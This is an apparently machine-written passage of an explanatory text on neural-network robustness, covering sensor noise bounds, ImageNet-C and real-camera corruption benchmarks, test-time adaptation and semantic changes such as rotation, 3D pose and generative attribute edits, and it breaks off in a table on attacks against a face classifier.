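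Kurosawa scales the noise to the power of each window, so loud windows receive more noise than quiet ones. At −5 dB, the total power of every window grows about 4.2-fold, so the louder of any two windows stays louder. He reports that loudness is the main difference between event and non-event windows in the borehole data. A detector that responds mainly to loudness could therefore pass this test at any noise level. CEPHALON's AUC on the borehole data was slightly higher at −10 dB (0.907) than at −5 dB (0.893), although with 150 test windows this difference may be chance. Noise in the ground does not grow with the event, so performance in the field could be quite different.

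In MuViS-C, sensor dropout improved the TST's rPC for stuck values from 2.53 to 1.73 but slightly worsened it for noise, from 1.84 to 1.89. This gives some support to Kurosawa's finding that the two kinds of tolerance are separate, and makes it less likely that sensor dropout generally helps against noise. It doesn't refute his result, because the dropout in MuViS-C was much heavier and the noise affected one channel at a time.

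### A probabilistic bound on the error under noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose a measure that works for any trained model, without access to its weights. They add Gaussian noise to the inputs of a whole dataset and compute the mean squared error, MSE_ε. Different draws of the noise give different errors. The measure is the lowest level that the error stays under with a chosen probability:

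ρ(σ, α) = the smallest θ for which P( MSE_ε ≤ θ ) ≥ 1 − α

The experiments use α = 0.05, so θ is the level that 95% of draws stay under. It is estimated by simulation, and a smaller θ means a more robust network. Each numerical feature gets noise with a standard deviation of σ times its own, while categorical features such as sex stay unchanged.

Dividing θ by the error without noise and plotting the result against σ gives a robustness curve. It starts near 1, and a value of 2 means that the bound has reached twice the clean error. Levene and Harris fit an S-shaped curve, the Gompertz function:

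f(σ) = d + (a − d)·exp( −exp( −b·(σ − c) ) )

Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, b sets the steepness and c is the point of fastest growth. The fit also gives a knee, where slow growth turns into fast growth. Levene and Harris recommend the knee as the limit of tolerable noise for three classification datasets. For two small regression datasets, they recommend the point where the bound doubles, because the error has already grown 7-fold or 18-fold at the knee.

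To compare curves, they also compute an index, which rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1 and measures how often it lies below the others. It gives almost the opposite order from the doubling point (all numeric features disturbed):

| Dataset | σ at which the bound doubles | Index (higher = more robust) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | not reached by σ = 1 | 0.28 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
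| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.153 | 0.17 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.99 |

The rescaling removes the size of the loss and keeps only the noise levels at which it occurs. The cancer-death network counts as the most robust because its curve is still far from its upper limit at σ = 1, but that limit is 242 times the clean error. The doubling point is more useful for someone who needs to know how much noise a sensor may have. The two regression datasets have only 31 points each, and Levene and Harris tested the networks on their training points, so these two rows are illustrations at most.

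The 95% bound applies to the average error over the dataset, not to each input. Suppose the example network receives the input (2, 1) with independent noise of σ = 0.15 on each reading, and its score without noise is correct. The 95% bound on the squared error is 0.48 for a single reading of the two sensors, but 0.13 for the average over 1,000 such readings, because large and small errors average out. On a large dataset, the bound is therefore close to the average error, and single errors can be much larger.

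The bound also assumes that the noise is Gaussian, has a mean of zero and is independent from one reading to the next. Sensor faults often break these assumptions. If x1 always reads 0.15 too low and x2 always reads 0.15 too high, the squared error is 0.24. Averaging over 1,000 readings does not reduce this error, which exceeds the bound of 0.13 even though neither sensor is off by more than the standard deviation of the noise.

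## Corrupted images: synthetic benchmarks and real cameras

A camera is a sensor with thousands or millions of channels, at least one per pixel. A disturbance usually affects many pixels at once, in a pattern that depends on where in the camera or scene it arises.

### From the scene to the image file

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) divides image capture into four steps, each of which can damage the image. Light arrives from the scene, a sensor turns it into an electrical signal, the camera processes the signal, and the result becomes an image file.

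Fog, smoke and dust scatter light before it reaches the camera, which blurs outlines and lowers contrast. Falling snow hides parts of the scene. Frost or mud on the lens can block part of the view, and an out-of-focus lens spreads the light from each point over several pixels.

Three settings control the exposure. The aperture is the opening of the lens, and a larger one lets in more light but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. The shutter speed sets how long the sensor collects light, and a long exposure blurs anything that moves. The ISO value sets how strongly the camera amplifies the signal, so a higher value brightens the picture without collecting more light. If the exposure is too high, the brightest pixels saturate, which means they reach their maximum value and lose all detail.

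The sensor adds noise. The camera then reduces this noise, adjusts the colours and usually compresses the image. Noise reduction may also remove fine detail, and JPEG compression discards detail to save space. Baek and colleagues point out that the quality of the electrical signal limits what any later processing can achieve.

### Why dark images are noisy

Light arrives as separate photons, at random moments. Divide the exposure into n very short intervals, and let a photon arrive in each with a small probability p, independently of the others. The number of photons then has a mean of N = n·p and a variance of n·p·(1 − p), which is almost exactly N when p is small. So

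shot noise = √N

relative shot noise = √N / N = 1 / √N

Four times as much light doubles the noise but halves it relative to the signal, so bright pixels look cleaner than dark ones even though they contain more noise.

The electronics add readout noise, which is roughly the same however much light arrives. This noise is independent of the random variation in the number of photons, so their variances add. In the following table, the readout noise has a standard deviation equivalent to 5 photons.

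| Photons collected | Shot noise | Shot and readout noise | Total as a share of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 7.1 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 11.2 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100.1 | 1% |

Raising the ISO value does not remove this noise, because it amplifies the noise already in the signal together with the signal.

The example network shows how this affects a classifier. If its two inputs are the brightness of two pixels, with a reading of 1 for every 100 photons and no readout noise, the readings at (2, 1) have standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.10. The score then has a margin of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so noise changes the answer in about 3% of photographs. With half the light, the margin falls to 0.25 but the standard deviation falls only to 0.19, so the answer changes in about 9% of photographs. With a quarter of the light, it changes in about 17%.

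Halving the brightness of a finished photograph in software also halves the noise, so the network's answer still changes in only 3% of cases. A photograph darkened in software can therefore be much easier for a network than one taken in the dark.

### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Most tests of corruption nevertheless edit finished photographs, because this is cheap and repeatable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the usual protocol with a benchmark called ImageNet-C. It starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and applies 15 corruptions in four groups:

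- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise (isolated wrong pixels)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 test corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image. The benchmark applies one corruption at a time, whereas bad weather often brings several at once. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions but allow training on any other images, including those with different distortions. They supply four more corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter on the lens, for use during development.

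To summarise the results, they compare each network with AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Let E(s, c) be a network's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and E_clean its error rate on the original images. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

and the relative corruption error is

relative CE(c) = Σ_s [ E(s, c) − E_clean ] / Σ_s [ E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean ]

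where the sums run over the five severities. The averages over all 15 corruptions are the mean corruption error (mCE) and the relative mCE, usually given in per cent. AlexNet scores 100 on both, and lower is better.

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network that researchers often use as a baseline. On images with Gaussian noise, its error rate averaged over the severities is about 70.9%, compared with 23.9% on clean images. AlexNet's error rate is 88.6% on the noisy images and 43.5% on the clean ones.

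CE = 70.9 / 88.6 = 80%

relative CE = (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 47.0 / 45.1 = 104%

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but noise raises its error rate slightly more than it raises AlexNet's. The pattern is similar when averaged across all 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 has a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0, with AlexNet set to 100 on both measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the move from AlexNet to ResNet made classifiers more accurate but barely changed their robustness to corruption.

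Converting the published values back to error rates gives an average error under corruption of about 61% for ResNet-50 and 79% for AlexNet. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is measured relative to AlexNet's errors, so it is not itself an error rate.

The two scores can also rank networks in opposite orders. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports results for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a clean error of 46.2%. Its mCE is 94.0, much worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, but its relative mCE works out at about 76, much better than the ordinary network's 105. As with the ratio rPC for faulty sensors, the higher clean error improves the relative score, but the ordinary network still gives more correct answers.

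Another weakness of the relative score is that the mildest corruptions have the most influence on the average. Brightness adds only 13 percentage points to AlexNet's clean error, while impulse noise adds 49. One extra point of error therefore raises a network's relative CE by 7.7 for brightness but only 2.0 for impulse noise.

### Training on altered images

Many of the gains on ImageNet-C came from data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. AugMix applies random chains of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results. DeepAugment passes each image through a second network, one designed to compress or sharpen images. It alters the output by randomly distorting that network's weights and intermediate values. Speckle noise augmentation simply multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to 1.

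The error rates below follow from the corruption errors that the two papers report. All values except the mCE are percentages of wrong answers.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 90 | 81 | 77 | 71 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 74 | 65 | 54 | 54 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50 with speckle noise | 24.2 | 46 | 63 | 53 | 52 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix and DeepAugment | 24.2 | 41 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 53.6 |

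Training with speckle noise cut the error on the three noise corruptions by 28 percentage points, but cut it by only 1 to 3 points on the other groups. A lower mCE therefore does not necessarily mean broader robustness. Combining AugMix and DeepAugment reduced error in every group, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images.

Larger networks and more data also helped. For ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network, Hendrycks and colleagues report an mCE of 66.7 with ordinary training and 51.7 after pretraining on about a billion Instagram images. With AugMix and DeepAugment instead of the extra images, it reached 44.5, or an average error of about 35% on corrupted images, compared with 20% on clean ones. These 2020 scores do not cover newer large pretrained vision models, some of which are included in the camera tests discussed later.

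Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment contains any of the 15 test corruptions, but this doesn't fully separate training from testing, because a method that blends shifted copies of an image can produce motion blur without having a motion blur operation. For example, suppose a row of five pixels has the values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. Averaging it with one copy shifted a pixel to the left and another shifted a pixel to the right gives 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, which is what a moving camera would record.

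Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, tested how much this matters. They trained networks on small images with 512 combinations of nine simple operations and measured how close each combination came to each test corruption. For this they described a transformation t by a vector f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a separate network. The distance from a training method to a corruption is then

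d = min_a ‖ f(a) − mean_c f(c) ‖

where a runs over 100,000 altered versions that the training method can produce and the mean is over random versions of the corruption. The minimum fits how networks learn. In a trial that mixed impulse noise with motion blur in training, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of noisy training images had almost reached zero. A few similar examples were enough.

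Shorter distances correlated with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, though the correlation was poor for brightness. Mintun and colleagues then built a new benchmark from corruptions that were far from those of ImageNet-C by their measure. The special augmentation methods did significantly worse on it than on ImageNet-C, although some still beat ordinary training. Part of the progress on ImageNet-C therefore came from training images that happened to resemble the test images, and the gain on an unusual corruption is likely to be smaller than the published mCE suggests.

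### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) raised a broader objection in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and compared synthetic changes with natural ones, meaning new, unedited photographs. The natural test sets included new images collected in the same way as the ImageNet test set, household objects in varied scenes and neighbouring video frames.

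Models that are more accurate on ordinary images tend to be more accurate on new ones too, so a high score alone doesn't show robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore fit a curve β that predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on the standard one, using only models without special robustness training. They define

effective robustness = acc_new − β(acc_standard)

If β predicts 70% accuracy for a model that reaches 72%, the model's effective robustness is 2 percentage points. By this measure, robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Most special training methods gave no effective robustness on the natural test sets. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, but this added only 1 to 2 points on the repeat ImageNet collection, and some models trained on far more data gained nothing.

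Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed, and collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr to check. The next table compares error rates on these photographs with those on ImageNet-C's four blur corruptions.

| Network | Synthetic blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65% | 58.7% |
| with adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |
| with speckle noise | 62% | 56.9% |
| with AugMix | 54% | 54.4% |
| with DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
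| with AugMix and DeepAugment | 45% | 51.7% |
| ResNet-152 (larger network) | 58% | 54.3% |

Every method that reduced the error on synthetic blur also reduced it on real blur. The network trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment has a slightly higher clean error than the ordinary ResNet-50, so its gain does not come from better clean accuracy. The gain therefore contradicts the claim that training on synthetic changes cannot help with natural images.

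But the two augmentation methods cut the synthetic error by 20 points and the real error by 7, so only about a third of the improvement carried over. The synthetic test also overestimated the ordinary network's real error and underestimated the augmented network's. The small differences in the right-hand column mean little, since an error rate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

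The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different natural changes. Taori and colleagues had no test set that isolated blur, noise or weather. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested changes of content, they also found little benefit from augmentation. A network trained to recognise types of shop in North American street photographs was wrong on 27% of new North American images and 57% of French ones, and the best augmentation method lowered the French figure only to 55%. Training on distorted images can help with real photographs that have similar distortions, but it does not teach a network to recognise shops that look different from those in its training images.

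Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic corruptions with real weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The tests used Cityscapes images with the 15 synthetic corruptions at severity 3, and ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The measure was mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the overlap of the predicted and true areas of each class by the total area they cover, then averages over classes.

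| Synthetic test | Real test | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy and write that researchers no longer need to photograph the real conditions. The results for individual conditions do not always support this. Performance in synthetic fog explains only about 12% of the variation in models' performance in real fog (0.349²), and performance under synthetic brightness changes explains 7% of the variation at night. Synthetic frost, an overlay of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The photon calculation above suggests one reason for the weak result at night, which is that editing the brightness of a daytime photograph does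 not reproduce the noise of a real night photograph. It also does not add headlights or street lamps.

A perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores across models would not show how well any one model works in real conditions. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40 in synthetic snow and 35, 25 and 15 in real snow. The correlation is 1, and the synthetic test identifies the best model, but it overestimates every score by 25 points. Across the ten networks that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, the correlation between synthetic and real blur is 0.87, but the synthetic test is off by up to 7 points for individual networks.

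The ACDC correlations do not control for clean accuracy either, so they may partly reflect that models that do well on clean images tend to do well on other images too. Taori and colleagues set out to remove this effect. Synthetic corruptions are useful for choosing between similar models, but an engineer still needs to measure a model's errors on photographs taken in fog before using it in fog.

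### Photographs from a controlled camera

Real photographs are hard to compare if the camera, the scene and the light all change at once. To separate these factors, Baek and colleagues built a studio in a completely dark room, with a screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on the screen and photographed each one repeatedly with the lamps on and off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

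The test part covers 1,000 of these pictures under 27 manual settings, combining three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures. Five more shots in each light use the camera's automatic exposure. The light reaching the sensor is proportional to the exposure time and inversely proportional to the square of the f-number, so the brightest setting (1/4 second at f/5) collects 250 × (16/5)² = 2,560 times as much light as the darkest (1/1000 second at f/16). By the square-root rule, relative shot noise is about 50 times as large in the darkest photographs. Some images lose so much detail that no classifier could recognise them.

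*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which replaces the glowing screen with objects that emit no light. Lighting matters more here because a printed picture, unlike a screen, cannot be seen in a dark room. The dataset has 192,000 photographs of 1,000 pictures, taken under six lighting conditions.

The 2025 study also tests a method called Lens, which chooses the camera settings for the network instead of for a human viewer. Lens photographs the same scene with several settings, runs the network on every photograph and keeps the answer with the highest confidence:

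confidence = e^(highest score) / Σ_c e^(score of class c)

It needs no labels and leaves the network unchanged. The following accuracies are percentages. "Random" is the average over the 27 manual settings.

| Network | Original pictures | ES: automatic | ES: random | ES: Lens | Diverse: automatic | Diverse: random | Diverse: Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million weights) | 86.0 | 32.1 | 50.4 | 78.6 | 17.6 | 12.0 | 43.3 |
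| EfficientNet-B3 (12 million) | 88.1 | 62.0 | 66.3 | 83.5 | 33.6 | 21.4 | 55.7 |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.9 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 93.0 | 45.5 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.8 | 93.1 | 62.8 | 35.3 | 82.9 |
| Average of 12 networks | 90.7 | 59.8 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 34.2 | 21.4 | 59.8 |

OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g are large networks published in 2023 and trained on very large image collections. They are far more robust than ResNet-50, but they still lose accuracy. With automatic exposure, DINOv2-g loses about 10 percentage points on ImageNet-ES and 32 on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

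Automatic exposure did worse on average than a random setting on ImageNet-ES, but better on ImageNet-ES Diverse. A bright screen in a dark room is probably a difficult case for automatic exposure.

Choosing the camera settings with Lens helped every network on both datasets. EfficientNet-B3 with Lens beat OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 50 times as many weights. Better settings can therefore help as much as a much larger network, but they don't always. DINOv2-g with automatic exposure beat ResNet-50 with Lens by 6 points on ImageNet-ES and 20 on ImageNet-ES Diverse. OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g both did best with Lens, so better settings also help large networks.

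The 2024 study reported an even larger benefit from a good setting, with ResNet-50 reaching 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet-ES. However, Baek and colleagues picked the best setting by its accuracy on the test photographs, which a camera in use cannot do. When the 2025 study chose one fixed setting for all 12 networks and both datasets, ResNet-50 reached only 49.5% on ImageNet-ES. A setting that works well for one scene or network may work poorly for another.

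Lens takes 2.41 seconds to photograph a scene with all 27 settings, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. A version restricted to the 18 fastest settings takes 0.16 seconds, in which the car travels about 2 metres. With ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, the faster version was about as accurate on ImageNet-ES, but accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because dim scenes need the long exposures that this version leaves out. Lens also relies on the network being less confident when it is wrong, but Baek and colleagues warn that poorly calibrated networks can be confidently wrong. Neither dataset includes moving scenes, and the cameras photographed flat pictures, so the results may differ for real objects.

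ImageNet-ES also tests augmentation without relying on edited images. The 2024 study trained ResNet-50 further in several ways and measured its accuracy on matching parts of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES.

| Further training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic colour changes | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Also AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Basic colour changes and studio photographs | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
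| All of these | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by nearly 6 points but slightly lowered it on the camera photographs in ImageNet-ES. This is good evidence that progress on the synthetic benchmark does not necessarily carry over to changes of exposure. Training on studio photographs improved accuracy on ImageNet-ES, but the training and test photographs came from the same room, screen and camera, with somewhat different settings. The gain may therefore depend on that similarity, which is the concern Mintun and colleagues raised about synthetic corruptions. A test with another camera would show how much of the gain is specific to this studio.

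### Adapting the network during use

A deployed network often receives many images in a row with the same corruption, for example during an hour of fog. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes an argument that ImageNet-C is therefore too pessimistic for many applications, because it tests networks without any prior knowledge of the corruption. Test-time adaptation adjusts the network during use, based on the unlabeled images it receives.

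The simplest methods change batch normalisation, a step inside many networks that subtracts a mean from each intermediate value and divides by a standard deviation. Both numbers normally come from the training data, but the adaptive version computes them from the current batch of images. If an intermediate value averages 2 on clean images and fog raises it by 3 on every image, subtracting the stored mean of 2 leaves the shift in place, while subtracting the new mean of 5 removes it. Another method, TENT, also adjusts the network to make its answers more confident.

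This works only if the images in a batch share the same disturbance. If overexposure raises the value by 3 in half of them and underexposure lowers it by 3 in the other half, the mean is still 2 and the adaptation corrects neither group. It may even do harm, because the standard deviation grows and dividing by it shrinks useful differences between images.

Baek and colleagues tested TENT and two forms of adaptive batch normalisation on photographs taken with automatic exposure. The results below are accuracies in per cent.

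| Network and dataset | No adaptation | Adaptive normalisation, two forms | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-ES | 39.2 | 30.7 and 34.2 | 32.0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet-ES Diverse | 13.1 | 15.8 and 20.0 | 16.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet-ES Diverse | 19.9 | 15.0 and 17.5 | 15.6 |

Adaptation helped in only one of the three cases, by at most 7 points, and Lens did better in all three. The tests used small networks and simple methods, and adaptation should be better suited to an hour of steady fog than to these studio photographs. Before deployment, an engineer can check whether adaptation helps by replaying a recorded sequence from the actual camera, in its original order, with adaptation switched on and off.

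## Semantic changes to the input: rotation, colour, pose and wording

A sharp, well-exposed photograph can still mislead a network because it shows a familiar object in an unfamiliar way, such as a bus lying on its side. A better camera doesn't help, because the recording has no defect. Before testing a network on such images, a tester has to establish that the change hasn't altered the correct answer.

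### When the label survives

A semantic change is a transformation T(x; θ) of an input x, where θ stands for a few meaningful parameters, such as an angle or a shift in colour. The tester also chooses a permitted range Θ within which the correct label y should stay the same. The network is robust to the change at x if

f(T(x; θ)) = y for every θ in Θ

*Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for five such changes to images, each with a single parameter. The brightness change adds the same number to every pixel, and the contrast change multiplies every pixel by the same number, with results cut off at the ends of the pixel range, 0 and 1. The saturation change multiplies the strength of the colours, so a factor of 0 leaves a greyscale image. The hue change moves every colour by the same angle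 around the colour wheel, and rotation turns the image about its centre.

Choosing Θ is harder than writing the formula because the permitted range depends on the image. A handwritten 6 is still a 6 after a rotation of 10 degrees, but after 180 degrees it reads as a 9, whereas an 8 still reads as an 8.

Whether a colour change preserves the correct label also depends on the task. Red and green are 120 degrees apart on the colour wheel, so a hue shift of 120 degrees turns a red traffic light green. The label stays the same if the network only has to find traffic lights, but it changes if the network has to decide whether the car should stop, and a network that still outputs "stop" is then wrong. The widest hue range that Sun and colleagues allow is a full turn in either direction, which includes this shift.

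Their widest brightness range goes down to −1, which makes every photograph completely black. A blackened photograph of a dog is identical to a blackened photograph of a cat, and a network gives the same answer to identical inputs. With 1,000 equally common classes, no network can get more than 0.1% of black images right, and the best output for a black image is a refusal to answer. The label must therefore be recoverable from the changed image, or the test measures missing information instead of robustness.

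Testers can decide whether a label is still correct after a change in several ways. The easiest is to apply a fixed rule, such as allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees, but the rule can be wrong for individual images. Human raters can check each image, but this is slow and expensive. Testers who use a 3D computer model of an object know the label from the start, because a bus is still a bus when it is upside down, although people may not recognise it from below. Testers who use a generative model, which produces edited images from patterns it has learned, rely on it to change only the requested attribute, without a guarantee that it will.

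### Why distance is a poor guide

Suppose the example network's two inputs are the brightness readings of two pixels. For positive readings, the network chooses class A whenever x1 is more than 1.6 times x2, so its choice depends only on the ratio of the readings.

Doubling both readings at (2, 1) moves the input by 2.24 but, like the dimmer light in the first section, leaves the ratio at 2 and the answer at A.

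Adding the same offset c to both readings is different, because it brings the ratio closer to 1. The first hidden value stays at 1 and the second grows, so

s = 1.5·1 − 0.5·(2 + 1.5·c) = 0.5 − 0.75·c

The answer changes once c passes 0.67, where the ratio has fallen to 2.67/1.67 = 1.6. At that point the input has moved by only 0.94, less than half as far as in the doubling that left the answer unchanged.

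A limit on distance can't separate these two cases, because any limit loose enough to allow the doubling also allows the harmful offset. At this input, a limit of 0.212 guarantees the answer but allows the light to brighten by only 9.5%.

Rotating this two-pixel image by 180 degrees swaps the readings to (1, 2), and the network changes its answer from A to B. If class A means that the left pixel is much brighter, B is correct, and keeping A would have been an error.

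Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that a slightly rotated picture looks much the same to a person but can be far from the original in pixel distance. They therefore limited how far an image could be rotated or shifted, rather than how much each pixel could change.

### Searching over rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size. For each image, they tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. The network passed only if it classified every version correctly. They compared this grid search with a single random change and with the worst of ten random changes.

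The following accuracies are percentages. CIFAR10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50. "Random changes" means that training included randomly rotated and shifted images.

| Dataset | Training | Unchanged | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST | Random changes | 99.5 | 99.4 | 98.3 | 95.8 |
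| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR10 | Random changes | 90.0 | 90.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet | Random changes | 66.0 | 68.6 | 50.6 | 32.9 |

On MNIST, the ordinary network looks reliable in the random test, which measures average-case robustness, but poor in the grid search, which measures worst-case robustness.

The middle columns also show that failures concentrate on certain images. If every ImageNet picture had the same 63.4% chance of being classified correctly after a random change, only 0.634^10, or about 1%, would be classified correctly after all ten changes. The actual figure was 48%, so many pictures are classified correctly under almost any permitted change, while others fail often.

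A rotated image loses its corners, so some of these errors might come from missing content. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and trained networks on the bordered images. On ImageNet, accuracy still fell from 73.6% to 15.4% in the grid search, so the missing corners do not explain the failures.

Gradient search, the usual method for finding harmful pixel changes, worked badly for rotations and shifts. It starts at a random angle and shift and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error. The error has many small peaks as the angle changes, and gradient search stops at the nearest one. On CIFAR10, a tester using only gradient search would have measured the ordinary network's accuracy as 62.7%, whereas the grid search reduced it to 2.8%.

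Simple search works well because there are so few parameters. In the example network at (2, 1), suppose the common offset may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The harmful offsets above 0.67 make up a sixth of this range, so one random try finds a failure 17% of the time and ten tries find at least one 84% of the time. But a grid becomes impractical as parameters are added. With 31 values per parameter, two parameters need 961 tests and five need about 29 million. A grid can also miss failures between the tested values, and only a proof over the whole range can rule these out.

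Training with random rotations and shifts nearly solved the problem on MNIST. On ImageNet it raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 10. Engstrom and colleagues got better results by drawing ten random changes for each training image and training on the one with the largest error. This raised worst-case accuracy on ImageNet to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on unchanged images, but training took about six times as long. Taking a vote over the network's predictions on several randomly changed copies of each image raised worst-case accuracy further, to 56%.

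### Turning objects in three dimensions

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used 3D computer models, which can show the back and underside of an object, unlike a rotated photograph. They bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. A renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene as a picture, placed each object at random angles and positions in front of a plain background.

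Inception-v3, an image classifier with 77% accuracy on ImageNet, recognised the typical object in only 3.09% of these random poses. Its accuracy was 83% on 36 ordinary views of each object, so the quality of the rendering was not the main problem. Lighting also made little difference. The gap between the best and worst of three light levels was typically 2.3 percentage points.

The 3% is not an estimate of how often a network would fail on the road, because upside-down buses are as common in the random sample as upright ones. The sample also covers a depth of 28 units, while the ordinary views came from distances of 4 to 8 units, so many of the random objects look small in the picture. Alcorn and colleagues themselves describe classifying an object in an arbitrary pose as an ill-posed task.

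A second experiment measured how small a harmful change can be, by starting from poses that the network recognised and changing one parameter at a time. The smallest harmful rotation was typically about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9 degrees for tilting it sideways and 10 degrees for turning it about its vertical axis. Many of the starting poses probably lay near the edge of a recognised region, because they came from the random sample and these regions are small. A standard view of the front of a bus may tolerate larger rotations.

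Alcorn and colleagues also emphasise that poses which fooled Inception-v3 fooled other networks. AlexNet failed on 99.9% of them, but it also failed on 99.7% of random poses of the same objects, so its result is little evidence that the networks share specific weaknesses. A more informative result is that YOLOv3, a network that locates objects and was trained on different photographs, failed on 75.5% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3.

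Training on difficult poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. AlexNet's error on random poses of the 30 training objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what those particular training objects look like from all sides.

Rendered images might also differ from photographs in ways that affect a network's predictions. To check, Alcorn and colleagues matched 116 renders to real photographs in the same pose and judged that most of the renders looked real when shown alone. They also found photographs of overturned and oddly placed vehicles that Inception-v3 misclassified, and reproduced those poses with their 3D models. This shows that the failures occur in real photographs, but it doesn't show how often.

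### Editing attributes with a generative model

A renderer needs a 3D model of every object, but a generative model can edit an ordinary photograph, for example by adding glasses to a face. Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, 2019) wrote the edited image as G(x, a), where G is the generative model, x is the original photograph, and a is a list of numbers that each control one attribute. They adjusted these numbers step by step, following the gradient, until the classifier's prediction changed.

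The classifier labelled faces as male or female and was right on 99.7% of unedited test images. The next table gives its percentage accuracy on 500 edited images. Random search tried ten random settings and kept the worst.

| Attributes the search could change | Gradient search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 52 | 89 |
| Age | 35 | 96 |
| Nose shape | 14 | 90 |
| Glasses, chubbiness and pale skin | 3 | 89 |
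| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1 | 81 |
| Five attributes, different generative model | 70.4 | 32.8 |

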